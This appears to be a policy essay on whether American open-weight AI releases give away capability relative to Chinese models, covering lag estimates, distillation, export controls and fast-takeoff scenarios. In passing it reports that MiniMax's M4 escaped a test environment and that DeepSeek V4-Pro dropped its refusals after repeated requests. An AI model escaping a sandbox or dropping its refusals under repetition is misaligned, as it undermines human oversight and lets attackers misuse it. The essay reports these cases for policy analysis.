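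Chip sales have not followed the nationality of models either. 凤凰网 reports that 41.6% of the leading models in Hugging Face's fall report were associated with Nvidia hardware, slightly more than in June. About half of the leading models came with no information about their training hardware, so Nvidia's share of the rest was over 80%. Chinese models are a majority of the most popular open models, but their rise has not visibly displaced Nvidia. Labs that trained on Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia chips may prefer not to say so. The figures also concern training, whereas most customers buy chips to run models.

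Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 is one of many American adaptations of Chinese models. Hugging Face's summer report, which 华尔街见闻 covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, found that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some had extra training, while others were compressed or converted for particular hardware. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new repositories in that period, many of them tuned for the company's own chips.

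Claims about standards are still mostly conjecture. Dunivin writes that open release can establish standards, attract developers and weaken competitors' paid services, citing sources that include a Stanford policy brief on China's open-weight models by Caroline Meinhardt and colleagues. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese government plans link open AI to technical standards and shared interfaces, but these plans are evidence only of Beijing's aims. The best evidence of an informal standard is that most research papers comparing several models now include Qwen. This gives toolmakers a reason to support Qwen first, but another popular model could replace it.

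There is also no good evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models commercially. Jin and colleagues found that company researchers in the United States often refer to Qwen and DeepSeek in papers, but that the models almost never appear in American patents. They suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from disclosing their use of the models, and that patents therefore understate it. Timing may also contribute, because the patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, and most of those visible in mid-2026 date from before Qwen's big lead.

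Models can also spread a country's values abroad. DeepSeek's models tend to avoid questions about subjects Beijing censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, or to give official answers. But a user with the weights can change this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. Most developers won't go to that trouble, particularly for tasks like sorting insurance claims. A country's values are most likely to spread through products like history tutors, where the answers matter and the developer may not notice the slant. Whether such products have changed many people's opinions is unknown.

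### If relations sour

Open weights give the supplier's government little leverage over users. A bank in Brazil that has downloaded gpt-oss can keep using it during any dispute with the US government. If it depended on Claude instead, the US government could cut off its access within hours, as it did to foreign users of Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Dunivin likewise notes that researchers who hold a model's weights are less exposed to sudden changes by its provider.

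Washington could still persuade American developers not to release a better version, but this would hurt the bank only gradually. It could also bar American companies from selling the bank cloud services or chips. That might hurt the bank a great deal, but it would work equally well if the bank were using Qwen.

Some evidence suggests that the fear of being cut off affects what developers use. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied the code of language-model projects on the programming site GitHub around major American policy events, including chip controls. Copying of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. New model releases around the same time could explain some of the difference. If independence is what attracts foreign users, the United States can't offer it while keeping the power to withdraw it.

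The same point makes Chinese open models less threatening. An American startup that uses Qwen would lose future versions if Beijing told Alibaba to stop sharing them, but its current product would keep working. The startup might also discover a hidden flaw in the model, whose training data it has never seen. Both risks are real but smaller than the risk of relying on a service run from China. Because Qwen gives Beijing less leverage than such a service would, Washington also gains less by replacing Qwen.

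An open model can bring its country softer influence, such as engineers who know its tools, foreign officials who have worked with its companies, and some goodwill. That may help an American company win a contract when its offer is close to a competitor's, but it won't force a foreign government to do anything.

### American models that could win users

American developers can gain users most easily with small models. These models account for most downloads, developers can run them cheaply, and many of their tasks don't need the best model. Llama 3.1 8B still had the most downloads in its class nearly two years after its release. Alibaba's Qwen models are hard to beat below 5 billion parameters, where the leading ones have about three times as many downloads as the best American models. American developers have done better between 7 and 50 billion parameters.

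American developers could also compete with models that are fairly capable but still easy to run. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single high-end chip, and it became by far the most popular model of its size. Chinese competition may be weaker here, since 华尔街见闻 reports that Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai have concentrated their new releases on larger models. Alibaba, however, offers models across the whole range of sizes.

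Convenience also affects which models developers adopt. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's rise to its permissive license and its range of sizes, which let a developer test an idea on a small model and move to a larger one later. Fully documented models such as Ai2's OLMo have a much smaller audience, with 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026.

Being among the best would matter more to the success of a very large American model. Customers of hosting services can leave as soon as something stronger or cheaper appears, so this kind of adoption disappears the fastest, even though it is the most expensive to win. Llama and DeepSeek both lost most of their share on OpenRouter within about seven months.

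These openings bring little lasting influence unless more releases follow the first. Meta had a suitable license, a range of model sizes and many users, but it lost its lead when it stopped offering attractive successors. A government that wants lasting adoption would do better to support a steady series of useful small and medium-sized models than one spectacular large one.

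## How much capability an American release gives away

An American release gives rivals little when a better model is already free to download. How much it gives away therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones and on who published the best open model.

### How long open models take to catch up

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the days between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, in June. Three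 earlier releases had lags between these two, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

Measuring the lag of open models only on release day understates it, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that it was four months. The average had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

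Epoch's result depends on what counts as catching up. Its index combines many benchmarks, so every score has some uncertainty. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

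Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months and found that the task length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. If the lag is *l* and the doubling time is *d*, closed models can handle tasks

2<sup>*l*/*d*</sup>

times as long as open models can. Here that is 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or about 1.74. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage about seven hours.

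Mozilla also estimated that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, which would mean they were catching up. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, partly because some open developers learn from closed models and would have no better ones to learn from once they caught up. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified version of METR's method, so its estimate of the lag is probably more reliable than its estimate of the difference between the two trends.

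Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately, since a model's general score may be a poor guide to it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. Models also attacked a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

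AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on those two results. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap in hacking narrowed, while the gap on Epoch's general measure widened slightly. The network result is weaker evidence than the other because AISI had few simulated networks to test on and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a plan that long.

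### Why the real gap is probably larger

Epoch gives two reasons to think its estimate is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves out some of the strongest American systems.

Open models can also be close to closed models on average but much weaker at particular tasks. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was much smaller on a test of command-line work, where K3 scored 88.3 and Sol, another closed model, scored 88.8. Open models will probably fall further behind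 on unfamiliar work than the command-line result suggests.

Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing something similar. If this is true, anyone who tests these models through their developers' own services may sometimes be testing Claude. AISI used other hosts, so its results shouldn't have this problem.

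Evaluations can also make open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But nobody has found evidence that they match the leading closed models. According to The Decoder, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tracked hacking ability since early 2025 and found Chinese models consistently behind American ones.

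Unreleased Chinese models matter too. If Moonshot has a private model that is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, an American release at Kimi's level gives Moonshot nothing, and one slightly above it may not either. A criminal group or a small country without its own AI lab, however, has only the models it can download or rent. Comparing an American release with public weights therefore tends to overstate what Chinese labs would gain from it, but the comparison works fairly well for everyone else.

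### Ergo, Kimi and a model that beats them

Let *s* be the American model's score and *b* the score of the best open model already available. As a first approximation, the release adds

*g* = max(0, *s* − *b*)

points to what rivals can download. The table applies this to Raschka's index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro sets *b* at 337. Only the first row describes a real release.

| American open release | Score | Points added |
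|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 323 | 0 |
| A model level with Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 0 |
| A model slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro | 345 | 8 |
| A model level with Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader | 368 | 31 |

By this measure, Ergo gave away no general capability. It would have had to improve by more than 14 points to give away any.

How much sooner a rival would get the capability is easier to interpret than points on an index. Moonshot published a model at Fable 5.1's level 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. If a Chinese lab would match Fable 5.2 equally quickly, an American company that published an equivalent model on the day Fable 5.2 came out would have given everyone else the capability about two months sooner. If Epoch's stricter test is a better guide, they would have had it six months sooner.

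As long as Chinese labs keep publishing at this pace, an American company that publishes a model as good as the best closed one on sale gives away a lead of roughly a few months at most, because Chinese open models are only that far behind. How much that lead is worth depends on how fast AI is improving.

Two past releases illustrate the difference. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and it scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had released a Qwen model that scored 145.8. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but gpt-oss-120b clearly wasn't much more capable than what people could already download, and it still gained a great many users.

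When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, American open models were still ahead of Chinese ones, and it was only 71 days behind the leading closed models. It gave Chinese developers a better model than any they could download from a Chinese lab. Chinese open models moved ahead late that year, so any advantage Meta gave away lasted several months.

Supporters of unrestricted promotion face a tradeoff. An American model that only matches Kimi gives rivals little new capability, but Kimi's users may not switch to it. A clearly better model would attract those users and also give rivals capability they didn't have. The tradeoff is smaller for the small and medium-sized models that are downloaded most, since their developers can compete on convenience and price.

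Small gains can also add up. If American and Chinese labs took turns beating each other's open models by five points, six releases would raise the best open score by 30 points. That is almost the entire gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2, yet each release would seem to give away little capability. A government that compares each release with the latest open model should also track the total gain across releases.

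### Recipes, special skills and cheap hardware

Rivals can still learn from a model with a lower overall score. Developers often publish a technical report with the weights, and it may describe a training method that other labs haven't tried. Ai2's OLMo models come with their data and code, so they reveal far more about how to train a model than Ergo does. But OLMo is well behind the frontier, and the leading Chinese labs probably know most of what is in it. If a lab with the best training methods were equally open, the details of its training would be more valuable to them than its weights.

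The weights also let a rival study the model's reasoning. Closed developers try to hide the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, because those steps make good training material. Interconnects suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's steps to users. The developer of an open model can't hide them, because another lab can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, without an account that could be shut down.

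An average score can hide a model's strength in a particular skill, so the capped-release rule compares models test by test. Ergo trails Kimi overall but led the other open models on all three of Amazon's internal tests. If those tests measure something Chinese labs find hard, releasing Ergo gave away more capability than its overall score suggests.

Two models with equal scores can also differ greatly in what they cost to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

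The hardware a model needs matters for the same reason. When Mozilla compared models in September 2026, the best one that fit on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis' main index, and the best one that fit on a single chip scored 23 points below. An American developer that closed either gap would release no new capability by the formula above, because much larger open models could already do the same work. But its model would help a country that has few advanced chips, and American export controls are meant to create that shortage.

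Tuning a model for particular chips gives less away when the developer controls the chips. Amazon optimized Ergo for processors that customers rent through its cloud, so most of the benefit stays with Amazon. Chinese engineers could adapt the weights to Huawei's chips, but they would have to do that work themselves and could do it for Kimi instead.

### Will Chinese labs keep publishing?

The comparison with Kimi favors American releases only as long as Chinese labs keep publishing stronger open-weight models. In late 2026, the US and Chinese governments both gave those labs reasons to slow down.

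Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. These companies had been renting there because they couldn't import the chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost overseas computing entirely. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the rule could push the launch into 2027.

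A longer gap between releases would increase the average lag even if every new model came out just as close to the frontier. Going from a release every six months to one every year would raise the newest model's average age from three months to six, so the average lag would grow by three months if Moonshot were the only lab that mattered. Releases from other labs would partly offset this, but the rule affects those labs as well, and less computing power would probably make each new model weaker too.

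Chinese developers may find ways around the chip shortage. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company claims performs as well as models three or four times its size. Labs that can't get more chips have an obvious reason to look for such efficiency gains.

Beijing's position is less clear. Xi Jinping said in July that the world should encourage open source, and some observers took this as a promise that Chinese releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese policymakers regularly insist on both aims without saying how to balance them.

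On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft would give open-source releases automatic licenses and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to publish models and license them abroad. For now the draft looks more like paperwork than a ban, but once every release needs a license, the government can stop granting them automatically. Catherine Thorbecke likewise argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could.

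Some Chinese companies have also started limiting what they release. On December 8, Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying the release of their most advanced weights. MiniMax said its new M4 model had found ways to break published encryption schemes and escape from a test environment. It restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to selected research institutions in China. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in making Chinese labs look responsible, but MiniMax's approach is much like capped release.

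If this becomes normal, the best open model may keep improving at ordinary work while its most dangerous skills improve slowly or not at all. An American release could then seem harmless based on its general score but still greatly increase what people can do in biology or hacking.

A Chinese slowdown would also weaken the argument that Chinese models will fill any gap the United States leaves. American developers would face less competition, so they could hold their position with weaker releases, and stronger releases would give away more capability. But Beijing can't withdraw what its companies have already published, so the capability openly available will not fall below the level set by Kimi K3.1 Pro.

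### What leaks from closed models

Keeping a model closed does not keep all of its capability in the United States. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic reported much higher figures for May to July. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in just 14 days of July. Part of the increase may reflect better detection.

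According to CyberScoop, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The number of exchanges doesn't establish this, because a lab could collect a hundred million answers and learn little it couldn't have learned from its own models, or gain a lot from a few well-chosen ones. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it has a commercial reason to present its rivals' success as copying.

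Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more modest claim in an April memorandum. He said that foreign companies couldn't reproduce American models' full capabilities this way but could sell similar models for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before adopting new restrictions.

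The timing of Kimi K3's release suggests that not all of its capability came from distilling the newest American model. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Fable was available to the public for only about 20 days before Moonshot unveiled K3, because the government's order had taken it offline for part of June. Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before Fable was available. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of training, and older Claude models may have helped earlier, but Moonshot also needed a strong model of its own to build on.

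The delay to GLM-5.5 is evidence on the other side. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better defenses against distillation. If blocking access to American models delays a Chinese one, distillation was presumably helping. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the chip shortage, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes as hitting Chinese developers at the same time.

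Both sides could be partly right, because distillation may save a lab months of work and a lot of money without being enough to produce a leading model. In that case, other labs already gain some capability from closed models, and the measured lag includes that effect. If American labs get better at stopping distillation, the lag should grow.

That leakage is not a good reason to publish the strongest weights, because publishing them would remove all the obstacles that distillers face now. A lab that distills Claude gets a partial copy, has to keep replacing banned accounts and can lose access altogether. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models that were easier to exploit. It also says it has seen no attempts on Mythos, which only selected partners can use.

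Distillation somewhat reduces what Chinese labs gain from American open releases. If they can already learn a skill from a closed model that anyone can pay to use, they gain less from an open model with the same skill. People who lack the staff or computing power to distill a model themselves gain more than those labs do.

### Attackers and defenders

For criminals, the relevant comparison is with the best model they can run privately, where no developer can monitor or ban them. The model's own guardrails may not stop them either. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

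Attackers also use closed models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted operations by criminals and suspected state-sponsored hackers who had used its Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They used Claude even though capable open models were free, perhaps because it was better or easier to use. Anthropic sees only its own service, so its findings can't show how many attackers had already moved to open models. They do show that a closed developer can sometimes catch attackers and cut them off, though often after they have done damage.

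AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In July, AISI could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Lambert judges that GLM 5.3, whose weights came out in about August, reached Mythos' level. By that judgment, defenders had roughly four months.

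It is hard to know whether that was enough, and even Lambert was nervous after the surge in vulnerability disclosures in October. A rise in disclosures can be good if defenders found the flaws first, but it puts organizations that install updates slowly at risk, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs.

Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. GLM-5.2 was then the strongest open model for hacking that AISI had tested, but it was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Defenders in that situation may not need a frontier model. An American model at GLM-5.2's level would have served them just as well while giving attackers almost nothing new.

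The case for publishing a stronger model is that defenders will eventually face attackers with better tools. A hospital with a small security team might never get into a program like the one for Mythos, but it could use an open model. However, the hospital would also have to find time to run the model and fix the flaws it finds, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Giving trusted defenders access first would leave them more time to prepare than releasing the model to everyone at once.

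## What a fast takeoff would change

A four-month lead is worth little if AI takes years to improve much, and a great deal if it improves greatly every few weeks. The formula for how much longer a task closed models can handle than open ones puts rough numbers on this:

*capability ratio* = 2<sup>*lag* / *doubling time*</sup>

Mozilla estimates the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time at 5.5 months, which makes the ratio 1.74. The table keeps the lag fixed and changes the speed. The last column uses a six-month lag, close to the upper estimates for late 2026.

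| Doubling time | Ratio with a 4.4-month lag | Ratio with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5.5 months | 1.74 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 4.6 | 8 |
| 1 month | 21 | 64 |

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open model, if it lags by 4.4 months, would manage a task of about two and a half hours if the length of task that models can manage doubles every two months. If that length doubles every month, the open model would manage only a 34-minute task.

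It isn't certain which row describes the present. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay (Favaro and Clark, 2026), puts the doubling time for task length at about four months, down from seven. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, was still using seven months in August 2026. The essay's examples don't clearly show a speedup. Claude models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that, so task length doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second.

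Task length is also getting harder to measure. METR, the research group behind the measure, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Task length is only one measure, and a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful. An insurer sorting claims might not notice the difference, while a lab that needs a week of unsupervised research might find only the model that handles longer tasks useful.

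The constant lag is an assumption too. In a fast takeoff, closed labs could use their best models for research before anyone else had them, which would lengthen the lag. But open developers would also have AI help, and they could keep learning from any closed models that labs sold access to.

### Last year's weights

A fast takeoff shortens the useful life of a released model. Suppose an American company publishes a model that equals the best closed one. A year later, the best models can handle tasks about 4.5 times as long if task length doubles every 5.5 months, or 64 times as long if it doubles every two months. A rival with models close to the new frontier has little use for the old weights, so the release gave away an advantage that would soon have disappeared.

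The benefits of the release shrink for the same reason. A foreign ministry that adopted the model would soon want to replace it, and its staff's familiarity with one American model would matter little if another model were far better. Chinese labs would have the same problem. Qwen's large following would help China less if everyone had to choose a model again every few months, so the United States would lose less by neglecting the adoption of its own models.

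Some uses don't depend on having the best model. An insurer can keep sorting claims with old weights for years. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus will still be a threat when far better models exist, unless defenders have used those better models to prepare. As a released model becomes obsolete, the advantage it gives rival countries therefore shrinks much more than the risk that criminals and terrorists will misuse it.

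### A release at the wrong moment

The most important exception is a model that can automate AI research. It would still be valuable after better models existed, because its owner could use it to build models like them.

Suppose an American lab develops the first model of this kind and its research then moves *k* times as fast as before. A rival would develop an equivalent on its own *l* months later. By then the American lab has made as much progress as it would once have made in

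*k* × *l*

months. If the lab had published the weights on the first day, a rival with equally good staff and as many chips could have made that progress too. With a lag of 4.4 months and no acceleration, the release gives away 4.4 months of progress. If research moves twice as fast, it gives away 8.8 months' worth at the old pace, and if research moves ten times as fast, it gives away 44 months' worth.

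This is a simplification, because *k* would probably change during those months and no rival has the same staff and chips. But it explains how two releases less than a year apart could have such different consequences. A rival might get little from the earlier model before it became obsolete, but might use the later one to help produce every model that followed.

A government would therefore need to recognize the threshold before the weights came out, and recent experience at Anthropic suggests that this is hard. The company has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), Anthropic will consider it met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic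 told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company had already met it by then.

There was a similar disagreement about the company's models from July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two sides disagreed even though METR's reviewers had seen a private version of the risk report and a lot of internal data. Officials judging an open model from its test scores would have much less information.

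A threshold based on the rate of progress also takes effect late, because nobody can measure the rate until some of the progress has happened. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026, about 13 months after the acceleration seems to have begun. A company could have released several open models in that time. A research trial like the one in the capped-release rule would produce a result sooner.

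### Weights without chips

Running a model and training its successor both take computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday its researchers put in. The tenth of researchers who used the most computing each used more than $7,000 worth a day at the prices customers pay. For 500 researchers to work that way, a rival would need $3.5 million of computing a day at those prices. An open model might be much cheaper to run, but the savings would apply only to the agents, not to the experiments they design.

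Cotra uses a simple economic model in which AI labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally. It can be written as

*progress* = √(*labor* × *experiment computing*)

Suppose a rival obtains the weights and matches the American lab's AI labor but has only a third of its computing power for experiments. The rival's research would move at √(1/3), or about 58%, of the American lab's speed. But AI labor also runs on chips, and if the rival has only a third as many chips for both purposes, its speed falls to a third of the American lab's. By the estimate Hedlin uses, the United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity, so everyone else combined has about a third as much.

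National chip totals can be misleading because American companies divide their chips among competing labs and millions of customers, while Beijing could concentrate Chinese chips on one project. A lab could also quickly move its existing chips to a downloaded model. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, those models' share of the chips in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the lost share went to other models.

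Still, a shortage of chips seems to limit the Chinese labs that would gain most from American weights. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, in the podcast that Lambert quotes, said Moonshot had "a big deficit in compute." If American chip controls hold, Moonshot might learn a lot from a strong American model but still be unable to run enough copies to keep pace. If smuggling or overseas rental undermines those controls, the same release helps Chinese labs far more.

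Falling costs weaken the limit over time. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for using a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months. If the cost of running a research-capable model fell that fast, a country with few chips could later do what only the richest labs can do at first. The delay would be worth less to the United States the longer the takeoff lasted.

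Criminals need fewer chips because they aren't trying to train a successor model, and they can steal what they need. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. It uses open-weight models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' graphics chips to find more victims. Chip controls would do little against an attack like that.

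### Signs of acceleration

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter published on July 28, 2026. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI down, but not to slow it down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Dean Ball, who thinks open weights slow AI down by discouraging investment, also signed.

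By one count on the day of publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers take a fast takeoff seriously, but weaker evidence that one is coming, because the signatories gave no data and said the amount of acceleration was hard to predict.

The best data came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal records and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many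 benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

These findings have large gaps. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. That is easier because METR took no payment from Anthropic. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent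 benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August.

If doubling Anthropic's pace also made task length grow twice as fast, the doubling time for task length would fall from 5.5 months to 2.75, and the task-length ratio for a 4.4-month lag would rise from 1.74 to about 3. That would noticeably increase the downside of releasing a model near the frontier, but the ratio would still be far below the 21 that monthly doubling would produce.

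Cotra thinks the finding implies that AI has multiplied researchers' labor by about ten. AI companies improve their models partly by spending more on training and partly by finding better methods. If AI has doubled the overall pace by improving only the methods, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods depend on experiments as well as labor, so under her square-root model AI must have multiplied labor by between four and nine. She raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If better AI keeps raising the multiplier, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts, within a year.

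The extrapolation is the weak point because the square-root model is a guess about how research works, and a small change to it would greatly change the multiplier. Staff estimates of their own productivity aren't reliable either. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), reports that when a podcast asked three AI researchers about a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity, John Schulman expected it in about two years and Charlie O'Neill in five to ten. People probably mean different things by productivity, because if Anthropic's staff are right, both forecasts were out of date within weeks.

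OpenAI's own account falls in between. The company says it now has the equivalent of a research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and people still chose what to research.

Some prominent forecasters expect human-level AI soon. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On November 25 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the thinking most people can do. In *Responding to objections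 to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has argued for the past year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. Hassabis' and Legg's dates are weak evidence about takeoff speed, since human-level AI could arrive in 2028 and then improve gradually.

### Why progress might stay gradual

Lambert has argued against a fast takeoff several times in 2026. He accepts that AI is transforming AI research and expects rapid progress, but he doubts that each improvement will make the next one bigger. His Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, from earlier in the year, gives three reasons.

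He argues first that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful to people, and the best researchers combine many conflicting ideas. In his account, over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training is getting the final 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

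His second reason is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of a project can be divided among *n* agents and the rest can't be divided at all, the project goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast. Suppose agents can share 90% of the work. Three agents make the project 2.5 times as fast, 30 make it 7.7 times as fast and 300 make it 9.7 times as fast. No number of agents can make it ten times as fast, because someone still has to do the remaining 10% in sequence. Lambert thinks that remainder consists largely of the best researchers' judgment and the time experiments take.

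Finally, labs have limited money and chips, and people will keep arguing about who gets them. In September Lambert added that companies that answer to shareholders may not be able to keep spending the same share of their growing computing power on research.

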